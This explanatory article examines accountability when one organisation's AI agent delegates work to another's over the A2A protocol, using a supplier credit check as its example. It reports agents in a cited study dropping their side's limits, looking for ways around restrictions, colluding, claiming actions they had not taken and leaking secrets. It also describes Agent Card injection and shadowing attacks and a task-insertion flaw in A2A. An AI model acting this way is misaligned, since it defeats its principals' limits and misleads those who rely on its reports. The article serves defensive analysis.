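# Who answers for what when one organisation's AI agent delegates work to another's

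## What happens when one organisation's AI agent hands work to another's?

In agent-to-agent delegation, one AI agent passes a task to another and acts on the result. If the agents belong to different organisations, a bad outcome raises questions about two separate duties. The delegating organisation must answer for handing over the task and relying on the result, while the organisation that runs the other agent must answer for how its service behaves. These duties are easy to confuse because the same lost money or missed delivery can involve both.

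"AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers a working description: most agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Usually a large language model does the planning, and conventional software "tools" carry out the actions, such as querying a database or placing an order. An agent can therefore send a payment instruction itself, rather than just drafting it for a person to send, as a chatbot would.

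Suppose a building firm buys its materials through an AI purchasing agent. A new supplier wants 100,000 euros in advance, so the purchasing agent asks a credit-checking company's AI agent whether the supplier is financially sound. The answer is "low risk", and the purchasing agent pays. The supplier then becomes insolvent without delivering the materials. The firm still has a claim against the supplier but may recover little or nothing, so it will look at who else was involved in the payment.

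In this case the building firm is the *delegating party*, the organisation whose agent hands out the task and uses the result. Its purchasing agent is the *delegating agent*, and the credit-checking agent is the *remote agent*. The *remote operator* is the company that runs the remote agent and can change, limit or stop it.

### One task, step by step

Two agents from different makers need common rules for such an exchange, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that supplies them. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. The first stable version came out on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that it is in live use in financial services and supply chains,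 both of which are involved in the supplier example.

The purchasing agent first has to find a credit checker. Each A2A agent has an *Agent Card*, a machine-readable description of its identity, skills, address and access rules. The remote operator publishes the card at a fixed path on its own web domain, where any other agent can look for it. The purchasing agent can also get the card from a registry, or the building firm's staff can enter it beforehand. If staff entered the card, a person chose the credit checker; otherwise the purchasing agent may have chosen it alone, "without a human brokering the handoff", in the foundation's words.

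The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to give the agent's name, a description, a version number, a list of skills and the formats it accepts and returns. The name of the organisation behind the agent and a cryptographic signature on the card are optional. The skills are free text. Ghumare advises developers to treat a skill's examples more like product copy than documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. No standard field holds an error rate or the age of the data behind an answer, so a credit company that wants to publish such figures has to put them in the description, linked documentation or a custom extension.

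Next the purchasing agent sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. Here it contains a question in plain words and the supplier's registration number. The remote agent can reply directly, which *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, describes as typical for immediate, self-contained exchanges. A direct reply leaves nothing to track. For longer work the remote agent opens a *task* and gives it an identification number, which only the remote agent can issue. By default the purchasing agent's call then stays open until the task ends or pauses for more input, but the purchasing agent can ask for the call to return immediately and follow progress in other ways.

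A task can be in any of eight working states (a ninth value stands for "unknown"):

| State | Meaning | In the credit check |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The request has arrived |
| Working | Processing is under way | The agent is looking up the supplier |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | Two companies share the supplier's name |
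| Authentication required | The remote agent needs credentials to go on | A paid register needs a login |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | "Low risk" comes back |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error | The company register is offline |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | The purchasing agent withdrew the request |
| Rejected | The remote agent has decided not to do the task | The service does not cover that country |

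The last four states are final. The remote agent itself reports "completed", which means that the work ran to its end without an error and is no evidence that the answer is right. None of the protocol's eleven core operations lets the other side accept or dispute a result, and a task in a final state takes no more messages. To query the rating, the purchasing agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one.

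The result should arrive as an *artifact*, the protocol's name for a task's output. Messages are for communication about the task, and the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. According to the specification, neither side should rely on messages to deliver critical information. A caveat sent only in a progress message may therefore never reach the building firm's files.

The protocol's role ends once the artifact is delivered. Treating "low risk" as good enough to release 100,000 euros is a separate step, the *decision to rely*, and it happens entirely on the building firm's side. The firm can reserve that decision for an employee, but in the supplier example it has left it to the purchasing agent.

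### What each side can see

A2A keeps the remote agent opaque by design. Under "opaque execution", one of the specification's guiding principles, agents work together on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans, their reasoning or the workings of their tools. The building firm therefore has the card, the task number, the sequence of states, whatever messages survive, and the artifact. It does not learn which language model the credit checker uses, which databases the agent consulted, whether a person looked at the result, or whether the agent passed part of the work to another agent. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the exchange "observable", which is true only of the traffic between the two agents.

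Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that opacity suits cooperation between organisations because each remains free to build its agent as it likes. A credit company also has a commercial reason to keep its agent opaque, since its scoring method is what it sells. But Xiong and colleagues find that opacity makes faults harder to trace, results harder to verify and liability harder to assign, and they expect serious use to need fuller records than the protocol guarantees.

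How much the opacity matters depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, singles out tasks whose results the delegating side can check for itself, such as a formal mathematical proof. The delegating side then hardly needs to trust whoever did the work. But the building firm cannot check a credit rating of "low risk" by reading it, and would learn that it was wrong only after the money had gone. Tomašev and colleagues add that opacity makes incompetence harder to distinguish from malice. The purchasing agent would receive the same two words whether someone had honestly misread the accounts or an attacker had planted the rating.

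The remote operator also lacks information. The credit company sees the request and the caller's credentials, but not the purchasing agent's instructions or what else the building firm knows about the supplier. It does not know that 100,000 euros depend on the answer unless the purchasing agent includes that in the message. The same question could come from a customer about to place a 500-euro order and pay on delivery.

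### The parties, and why the agents are not among them

Besides the delegating party and the remote operator, two others can have a stake. The *model developer* trains the language model inside an agent, and the same developer may well supply both organisations. An *outsider* is someone harmed by the task who has no contract with the delegating party or the remote operator. For example, a shopkeeper who has rented space in the building from the firm's customer could be an outsider if the missing materials delay construction.

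IMDA's longer list separates model developers, tool providers, providers of platforms for building agents, providers of finished agent systems, deployers, end users and third parties. IMDA presents these roles as archetypes because one organisation can fill several of them. The credit company might have built its agent itself or bought it from a system provider. In either case, it is the "remote operator" because it offers the service to the building firm.

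Neither agent can answer for the work because, according to IMDA's paper, agents are neither human nor legal persons, and nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable for harm. The position is similar in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, has issued a legal statement, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the taskforce firmly rejects the idea that an AI system could be liable, because a system without legal personality can neither owe duties nor incur liabilities.

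*Should the law treat autonomous AI 'agents' as legal persons?* (2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, argues that agents now decide and act independently, and that the law should start treating them, in place of their creators or users, as legal persons. Legal Futures reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has discussed the idea and set out reasons against it. Developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and an AI system would need some way to hold money before a claim against it was worth bringing. Both objections apply to the supplier example. If the credit-checking agent alone were liable, the building firm would be suing software with no bank account, and the company able to repair that software would have less reason to do so.

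Assigning these duties to an AI agent does not give the building firm anyone to question or sue, though engineers sometimes write as if agents could take them on. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of responsibility and accountability in their definition of intelligent delegation, and their framework allows the recipient to be an AI. That definition may serve well enough for designing roles and permissions in software.

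### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion about who answers for what arises because the word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Boxer (2014) goes through sense by sense in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms (cause). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions (mental capacity). The courts held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property (liability).

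*Causing something* is the least demanding of these and implies no blame, since even storms and software can do it. If the purchasing agent would not have paid without the "low risk" answer, then that answer was a cause of the payment, just as a flood in the supplier's warehouse might have been a cause of the supplier's failure.

*Being responsible for a task* is Hart's role-responsibility, a duty that comes with a position. Hart used "position" loosely, so if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each is responsible in this sense. The credit company takes on such a role when it offers credit checks to other companies' agents. Its *responsibility for service behaviour* is the duty to make the service perform as declared, disclose its limits and correct its faults. The company had this duty before the building firm sent its first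 message, and would have it even if every rating had turned out well.

Hart's scheme has no separate category for *being accountable for a decision*. The usual source for this idea is Mark Bovens, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, an auditor or a court, so the definition also applies to companies. Suppose the building firm's owners ask its managers why the firm paid the whole sum in advance on the basis of one check. The managers have to give reasons, the owners can question them further, and someone may lose their job.

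Bovens insists on the last element, the possibility of consequences, because without it an account is only information that the actor chose to give. Openness is not sufficient either, because the firm could publish every payment log it has without any particular person examining its conduct. He also points out that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". This can matter when the two companies are in different countries and have to translate a contract.

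*Being liable* means having a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The credit company is liable for part of the 100,000 euros if a court orders it to make good that part, and the building firm is liable to the shopkeeper if a court orders it to pay compensation. A court judgment is one of the consequences Bovens has in mind, but there can be accountability without one, as when an ombudsman with no power to punish still secures redress. Liability does not always require fault. IMDA cites the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, under which a landowner may have to pay for damage from something dangerous that escapes from the land, without proof of carelessness.

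Hart's remaining sense, capacity, is roughly the ability to appreciate reasons and act on them. Agents' lack of this ability can't be the whole case for leaving them out, because a limited company has no mind of its own either, and courts routinely hold companies liable. The credit company, unlike its agent, has legal personality, money to pay a judgment, and staff who can explain what the company did.

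## What must the delegating party answer for?

The building firm also has staff who can explain its conduct, and they have more to explain than the payment. Before the 100,000 euros left its account, the firm or its purchasing agent chose to ask an outside agent, picked the credit company, worded the question, selected the information to send, accepted the answer and decided to pay the whole sum because of it. The owners, an auditor or a court may ask about any of these decisions, including those the purchasing agent made alone.

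### Whether to delegate at all

Few firms have had to decide what the delegating party must answer for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reports that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately in mid-2026. It draws on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups.

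How much a firm can control depends on where the other agent runs. A company that runs every agent itself can change any of them, and companies on a shared platform at least have common rules. On the open internet, nobody vouches for the agents, and Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. This includes a credit checker that the purchasing agent finds through a public Agent Card.

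The task matters too. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven traits that bear on delegation, and three count heavily here: how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the delegating side can check the result. An advance payment of 100,000 euros based on an unexplained rating does badly on all three. The firm could accept the same rating without much thought for a small order payable on delivery. Some tasks are too small to delegate, because finding an agent, agreeing terms and checking the work would cost more than the task is worth.

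To make a justifiable decision, the firm therefore starts from the loss it could bear and compares the outside agent with the alternatives, such as an employee who reads the supplier's accounts or a credit agency it has used for years. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar assessment before deployment, covering what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how independently it works. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), is stricter, advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The best evidence would be a document written before the loss that sets out which kinds of task the purchasing agent may delegate to outside agents and the largest sum that may depend on the answer.

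### Whom to choose

An Agent Card is an advertisement, and the purchasing agent's language model reads it as input. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten ways to exploit this. For example, a card can contain instructions to the model reading it, give an unsupported accuracy figure, or list skills the agent doesn't have. A cryptographic signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true. Approving a company in advance isn't a complete safeguard either, because an attacker who breaks into the company's website can replace its card.

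The same researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, so the open market is still tiny. They also built a screening tool that runs simple checks on each card and then uses a language model to judge the text. When they planted attacks in real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards covering all ten attacks, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. A firm that says it screened the credit company's card should therefore be ready to say which model it used.

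Screening removes dishonest cards, but a credit checker that is honest and incompetent would still pass. To judge competence, the firm needs a track record, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs. A checker that mostly rates large, healthy companies will nearly always be right, so the building firm can learn little from its record about how well it would rate a new supplier that wants payment in advance.

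Reid and colleagues recommend that a firm have a written policy on which unknown agents its own agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when to break off. If the firm had such a policy and followed it, the choice is defensible even though it turned out badly. To defend the choice, the firm would need the policy, a copy of the card as it stood on the day, and a record comparing the credit company's earlier ratings with what later happened to the suppliers. The credit company answers for what it should have disclosed about itself.

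### When software makes the choice

Perhaps nobody at the building firm had heard of the credit company until the supplier failed. The purchasing agent had found it in a registry and picked it within seconds. *SSR* (2026), a paper on agent discovery, starts from the simplest method of selection, in which a language model is given every available card and picks one. That becomes harder as the registry grows, so the paper's own method first ranks the cards by how well they fit the task and passes only the top few to the model. If the limit is five, a credit checker ranked sixth cannot be picked, however good it is.

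Srinivasan argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that existing law fits this badly because "no human chose the specific combination of agents". Product liability has rules for companies that assemble goods from other companies' parts, but they assume that the assembler knew the parts. An employer's liability for its staff depends on someone having authorised the act. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the statute does not settle which company loses that defence when three companies' agents caused the harm together. Srinivasan suggests, among other remedies, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. In the supplier example, that would be whoever built the purchasing agent, which may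 well be a software company rather than the building firm.

These difficulties mostly concern compensation. Accountability is easier to assign, because people at the firm made several choices before the agent made its own. They let the agent pick its own helpers, connected it to a particular registry, accepted a shortlist setting, and authorised it to pay 100,000 euros on the basis of a single answer. These choices amount to a policy, even if nobody wrote it down, and the firm can answer for a policy without having approved each selection made under it. Managers answer for their staff in much the same way. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable party that answers for it.

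*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives another reason to hold people responsible. A scientist tempted to fudge a safety check knows that her employer may punish her, which helps keep her honest. When an AI system fudges one, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. If those people don't answer for the agent's choices, nobody has a reason to be careful about those choices.

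The firm has a serious objection, which is that nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose this company out of hundreds, perhaps because of one planted sentence in a card. In its summary of the Singapore framework, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia says that organisations remain accountable for their agents, but that this is harder when an agent's actions emerge from interactions instead of fixed logic. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for account holders on online platforms, proposes that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. For the account holder, it lists only deliberate misconduct, such as authorising a malicious agent or knowingly overriding a required warning. By that standard, a firm that was merely unlucky would have nothing to answer for.

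But the same principle also counts against the building firm when the risk is a bad selection. Even if the firm could not foresee which credit company its agent would choose, it could foresee that an agent choosing freely from an open registry would sometimes choose badly. It could have restricted the registry, capped the payment or required a second source, and the credit company could have done none of these things. The objection is much stronger if the firm had taken all these steps and an attacker still got through. The firm would still have to explain itself, but it would have a good explanation, which the owners could accept under Bovens's definition of accountability.

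### What to ask

"Is this supplier financially sound?" is a poor question from a firm that is about to pay in advance, because a company can be solvent today and fail before it delivers. The answer "low risk" might describe the chance of default over the next year, or only how the supplier compares with others in its trade. Reid and colleagues use the term *semantic divergence* for cases where two organisations' agents use the same word with different meanings. Their examples are ordinary words such as "deadline" and "authorised". A shared data format does not solve the problem, because both agents can fill in the same field but interpret it differently, with no sign to either that something has gone wrong.

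A better request would name the event the firm is worried about (the supplier failing before delivery), the period and the sum at stake. It would also ask for the date and source of the accounts behind the rating. For bigger jobs, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the request also set resource limits, the frequency of progress reports and the certificates the remote agent must hold.

Agents don't reliably write such requests by themselves. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a Salesforce-led study of agents that work for different parties, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that agents often changed their own side's limits when they passed a task on, such as by dropping a price ceiling or an approval step. Some asked another agent to analyse documents that only the asker had. A few of the receiving agents replied that they did not have the file, but others answered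 without mentioning that they lacked it. To defend its question, the building firm therefore needs both the request and the instruction behind it, so that someone can compare the two.

### What data and permissions to hand over

A more detailed question also reveals more. If the credit company knows that 100,000 euros depend on its answer, it can judge how careful to be, but it also learns about a deal that the firm may prefer to keep private. Reid and colleagues stress that a firm cannot take data back once another organisation has it.

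An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how access can spread without anyone deciding that it should. In one example, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks another agent to summarise them, and that agent then works on customer records that no one gave it permission to use. In another, revenue figures leave the company through steps that each look harmless. An agent allowed to read quarterly revenue passes the figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart.

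The article recommends that an agent receiving a task always get fewer permissions than the agent that sent it, and that each permission state its purpose. Its author is developing such a scheme, so has an interest in readers accepting the diagnosis, but the principle is an old one in computer security. Tomašev and colleagues take a similar position and would have sensitive permissions expire when the task ends. The credit checker, for example, needs the supplier's registration number, the sum and the delivery date, but not the contract, the firm's bank details or a login to its accounts.

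Telling an agent to be discreet may not be enough. In a lease negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the seller's agent had written orders not to reveal the lowest price its side would accept. It confirmed the agreed terms by pasting in its whole record, including that price, $350,000. Reid and colleagues describe a safer design, in which the agent gets placeholders instead of the real data, and separate software fills in only the values the recipient is allowed to see. The firm can show that it took care by producing the list of permitted fields and a copy of what it sent.

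### Whether to believe the result

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish four ways to check a result, and none of them is free.

| Method | What it can show | What it costs | In the credit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The result passes a test that the delegating party can run itself | Staff time and expertise, or a ready set of tests | An employee reads the accounts behind the rating |
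| Third party | An auditor, expert or panel agrees with the result | A fee and a delay | An independent analyst reviews the rating |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular program produced this output from this input | Extra computation and a slower answer | The credit company proves that its scoring program ran correctly |
| Comparison of several answers | Several agents reach the same result | Payment for each answer | The firm asks three credit checkers |

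The delegating party can inspect computer code directly by testing it, but with a credit rating it can inspect only the accounts behind the rating. If it asks a third party to check the work, it still has to trust somebody, but it can choose someone with no stake in the first answer.

The cryptographic method uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation ran correctly without seeing its private inputs. This would suit a credit company that wants to keep its data secret. But if the supplier had falsified its accounts and the program rated it "low risk", the proof would show only that the program had processed those accounts correctly.

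The firm can ask several agents and compare their answers. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a version that rewards only the agents that give the majority answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the agents share a source or a language model, because they can all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues add that a firm usually cannot see which models other organisations use, so it may not know whether the answers are independent.

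Because some tasks are much easier to check than others, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent may delegate a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome. They call this *contract-first decomposition*. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing it into smaller tasks until each one can be verified with an available check.

Part of the credit check can be divided into tasks whose answers the firm can compare with a public record, such as finding out whether the supplier is on the company register, finding the date of its latest accounts, and looking for insolvency proceedings. The firm also needs a judgement of whether the supplier will survive until it delivers, and dividing the work further does not make that judgement verifiable. Under a strict reading of the rule, the firm would have to make that judgement itself, although that is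 what it wanted to buy.

The proposal is a good guide to which parts of a task are safe to delegate, but it would rule out a lot of useful expert advice. It acknowledges that people can disagree about subjective work even when the criteria are precise, and that some errors are discovered only long after a task has closed. It also predicts that competition will push agents to skip expensive checks, and calls for compulsory minimum checks for some kinds of task, including financial transactions.

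### Do agents check each other's claims?

If the building firm lets its purchasing agent decide whether to rely on the other agent, it needs to know whether its agent would make any of these checks unprompted. The most direct evidence comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The scenarios covered legal work (224), data requests in a growing company (83), customer records (48), software engineering (46), commerce (32), contract negotiation (26), risk management (19) and security incidents (10). The agents' interests matched in some scenarios and clashed in others.

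Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, with its own documents, tools, credentials and written brief. The agents shared no files, so an agent that needed another agent's document had to ask for it. They could list the other agents, send messages and wait for replies through a hub outside the containers, and the lead agent could submit the finished work. The researchers used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, running in three *harnesses*, the software that turns a model's output into actions.

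The runs were scored at three levels. L0 covers what the computing environment recorded, such as tool calls and changes to files. L1 covers whether the finished work was correct, and L2 covers how each agent behaved, including whether it leaked secrets or made things up. One dispute over a broken service agreement shows why the levels were kept separate. Both sides filed a matching settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten L1 checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed a confidential finding about the cause of an incident to win the argument.

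From the recordings the researchers derived 20 ways in which agents fail when they work across organisations:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation (5) | Contacts nobody, though a listed agent holds what the task needs; makes contact only when the task's wording points to it; wrongly concludes that it lacks an ability; asks but does not use the reply; changes a limit when passing the task on |
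| Grounding and consistency (5) | Asks another agent to analyse the asker's own material; files before a reply arrives; declares a document unavailable without asking its holder; files a record that conflicts with the other side's; loses the link between an action and the instruction behind it |
| Verification (4) | Never goes back to a source to test a claim; treats a report of evidence as the evidence; notices a contradiction and carries on; has all the facts of a contradiction but never draws the conclusion |
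| Conduct and fidelity (6) | Claims to have done something it has not done; reveals private information; follows a private instruction against the evidence; colludes to defeat the rules; searches for a way around restrictions; acts on an approval outside its period of validity |

The important finding for the building firm is that no agent in any run fetched a document again or returned to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid calculations. One lead agent was told of news reports that confirmed an answer. It filed the answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the reports. The reports were real and the answer was right, but the lead agent had no way of knowing that.

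Even agents that noticed a problem often did nothing useful about it. In one case, a shopping agent tried to buy eight tents. The merchant's agent said it had only two, with more due from the factory in 18 days, although there were 40 in the warehouse. The shopping agent found a public shipping list that contradicted this claim and pointed out the contradiction. When the merchant's agent repeated the claim, the shopping agent gave up and recorded no purchase.

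The study has limits. AI tools did much of the tagging, and although people checked the tags that mattered most, the researchers accept that they may have missed some failures. Each company's models ran only in a harness that suited them, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The researchers make claims about which failures occur, not how often. The study also gives no count of the runs in which an agent had the means to check a claim, and the containers put many sources out of reach, so the absence of any re-checking, though striking, does not mean that agents passed up 2,500 good opportunities.

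Still, the building firm can't safely assume that its purchasing agent will look up the supplier's accounts unprompted. Checks did take place when the scenario required them. In one software release, an automatic comparison rejected a file that did not match the original, and approval came only after a later version matched exactly. The building firm could similarly have its payment system refuse any large advance until it has retrieved the supplier's latest accounts from the public register, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent.

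### What to do with the result

The firm could have acted on the rating but limited its possible loss by paying 20,000 euros in advance and the rest on delivery, or by asking the supplier for a bank guarantee. A doubtful answer can be good enough for a small commitment, and keeping the commitment small often costs less than finding out whether the answer is right.

The firm should confirm its agent's authority just before any commitment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend 20,000 dollars. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before closing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the manager time to cancel.

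IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that people cannot watch every step of every agent. An advance of 100,000 euros to a new supplier is an obvious candidate for approval. But people tend to trust automated output too readily, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests begin to approve them by habit. They also warn against putting someone in the process just to take the blame. A clerk who sees only the words "low risk" and an approval button has no more information than the purchasing agent had. To make a real decision, the clerk needs the accounts, enough time to read them and the authority to refuse.

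The firm can show whether its reviewers had these things. IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the clerk approved 400 payments in a row, spending a few seconds on each, the firm will struggle to persuade its owners that anyone reviewed the one that went wrong.

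## What must the remote operator answer for?

A clerk with the accounts and the authority to refuse can stop a payment but can't repair the service that produced the rating. Only the credit company can, because it chooses the data, the scoring method and the language model. Its responsibility for service behaviour has eight parts, and a customer can check some of them far better than others.

| Duty | In the credit check | What a customer can measure | What only the operator can see |
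|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the Agent Card declares | Rate companies in the listed countries, in the declared format | Replies to sample requests | How the agent reached its answer |
| Be accurate within stated limits | Keep wrong ratings below a published rate | Its own ratings against later insolvencies | Results across all customers |
| Be available | Answer when called, within a stated time | Nearly everything, by timing its calls | The cause of an outage |
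| Be secure | Keep each customer's requests private | Very little | Break-ins and access logs |
| Keep to the permissions given | Use a customer's login only for the search it asked for | Activity on accounts the customer owns | What happens to the data afterwards |
| Refuse harmful tasks | Decline to track a director's private life | Replies to test requests | How many harmful requests get through |
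| Announce changes of model or version | Warn customers before replacing the language model | Whether a notice came | Changes that nobody announced |
| Report known faults | Tell customers which ratings used outdated accounts | Whether a report came | When staff first knew |

*Accuracy* needs a stated limit because nobody can promise that every rating will prove right. Suppose the credit company states that about 1% of the suppliers it rates "low risk" become insolvent within a year. The building firm's supplier could be in that 1%, so its failure alone does not show that the service was faulty. If 40 of 1,000 such suppliers failed instead of the expected 10, the company would need to explain the difference. But the building firm buys only a few ratings a year, so it would probably never notice the extra failures.

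*Security* includes keeping customers' tasks and data separate, and following the A2A protocol does not guarantee this. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, turned the protocol's specification into a formal model and searched it for attacks that break none of the rules. They found eleven weaknesses. One lets a logged-in customer insert a task into another customer's conversation and read its contents, because the protocol does not tie a conversation to its owner. A competitor could use this to learn which suppliers the building firm was checking. The credit company therefore has to add its own ownership check.

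*Keeping to permissions* matters when the credit checker needs, say, the building firm's login to a paid company register. The checker can pause the task and ask for it. Ghumare points out that the pause does not itself authorise anything, and that the agent must not assume a login given at one pause covers later messages on the same task. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, an expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force by King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), recommends credentials that last only hours or days. The building firm could spot an unauthorised search in the register's log, but not misuse of the documents the search produced.

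*Refusing harmful tasks* is difficult if the agent judges each request separately. A customer might ask for a director's address, then relatives' names, then regular appointments, giving a plausible reason each time. The credit company can look for such a series in its records, unless the customer has spread the requests over several services.

### What an Agent Card promises

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count 14 fields in an Agent Card under version 1.0 of the protocol, eight of them compulsory. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is strict about the technical fields. For example, a card must accurately declare the address at which the agent takes requests. The specification is looser about skills, which it calls "largely a descriptive concept" covering things the agent "is likely to succeed at". If a card lists "supplier credit checks", a purchasing agent can therefore infer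 that the service will probably manage one. The card need not state how often the ratings are right, or what "low risk" means.

In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, a manifesto by specialists in software services, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that agents advertise through "unverified, non-binding natural language descriptions", whereas ordinary web services publish formal interface descriptions. The contrast is fair, but a formal interface description mostly fixes the form of a request and its reply, so a wrong rating in the right format would still comply with it.

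The A2A protocol also does not settle whether the card's wording legally binds the credit company. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), A2A does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations, so the answer depends on their contract and the applicable law.

Many operators do not yet publish a readable card. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that 65 organisations in its catalogue publish a card, but only ten publish one that a client following the specification can read. Some of the others put the skills in the wrong structure or publish nothing at the standard address. API Evangelist blames a lack of feedback, because an operator that publishes a broken card gets no error message.

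A few plain sentences in the card's description would make it much more useful, because customers could hold the credit company to them. The company could list the countries it covers, define "low risk" as a chance of insolvency below 1% over the next twelve months, and warn that it relies on published accounts and does not audit them.

### What a signature on the card proves

To sign its card, the credit company uses software that leaves out the signature field and puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. The software then computes a signature from that text with a secret key. The purchasing agent's software puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a word of the card since the company signed it.

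This protects against *shadowing*, in which an attacker copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. But the attacker could sign the altered card with a different key, so the purchasing agent's software needs to know which key belongs to the credit company. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys, and recommends, but does not require, that they verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Ghumare adds that even if the signature is valid, the customer still has to decide whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

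So a signature shows where the card came from, but not whether its claims are true. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that everyone followed every rule and used every optional safeguard, including signatures. Even then, a dishonest agent could advertise skills it lacked, collect confidential data and return invented results without causing a protocol error. The signature also doesn't tie the card to a particular language model, so the credit company could replace its model and the old signed card would still pass the check.

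A customer who wants evidence for the claims needs an *attestation*, a signed statement by someone who has done or checked something. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' identities, gives an example in which an independent issuer signs an agent's test results. The agent scored 0.785 out of 1 overall on a general benchmark, with separate marks such as 0.82 for planning and 0.75 for using shopping tools. The attestation links to the full report and identifies the exact test data. This format would suit a credit checker, but the building firm would want a test on suppliers' accounts instead of shopping.

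What the signer checked also matters. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sorts packaged agent skills into four levels: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and confirms that its effects stay within its listed capabilities. At the "formal" level, a machine-checkable proof shows this. Even such a proof would not make a credit rating more reliable, because it covers what the software can do and not whether its answers are right.

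*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a common format for capability claims, in optional extra fields next to each skill on the Agent Card. A customer's agent that found no such fields would treat the service with caution and do its own screening. The title refers to George Akerlof's argument that used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, which drives the sellers of good cars out of the market. Good credit checkers face the same problem if weak ones can publish identical cards. To help customers tell them apart, the paper also proposes a separate log of attestations and reputation records, which any customer's agent could read and where entries could be added but not changed. The paper supports the proposal with theory and an illustrative simulation, not with measurements from a live system.

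### Wrong answers that arrive on time

Companies usually set numerical targets for a service in a *service-level agreement* (SLA), most commonly for availability. If the credit company promises 99.9% availability, its service can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An availability target works well for failures that customers can see. OpenAI (2026) reported such a failure on 4 March 2026, when a scheduling system carried out too many queued actions at once and reduced capacity for about 30 minutes. Some requests failed and others were slow, so customers' software could detect the problem and retry.

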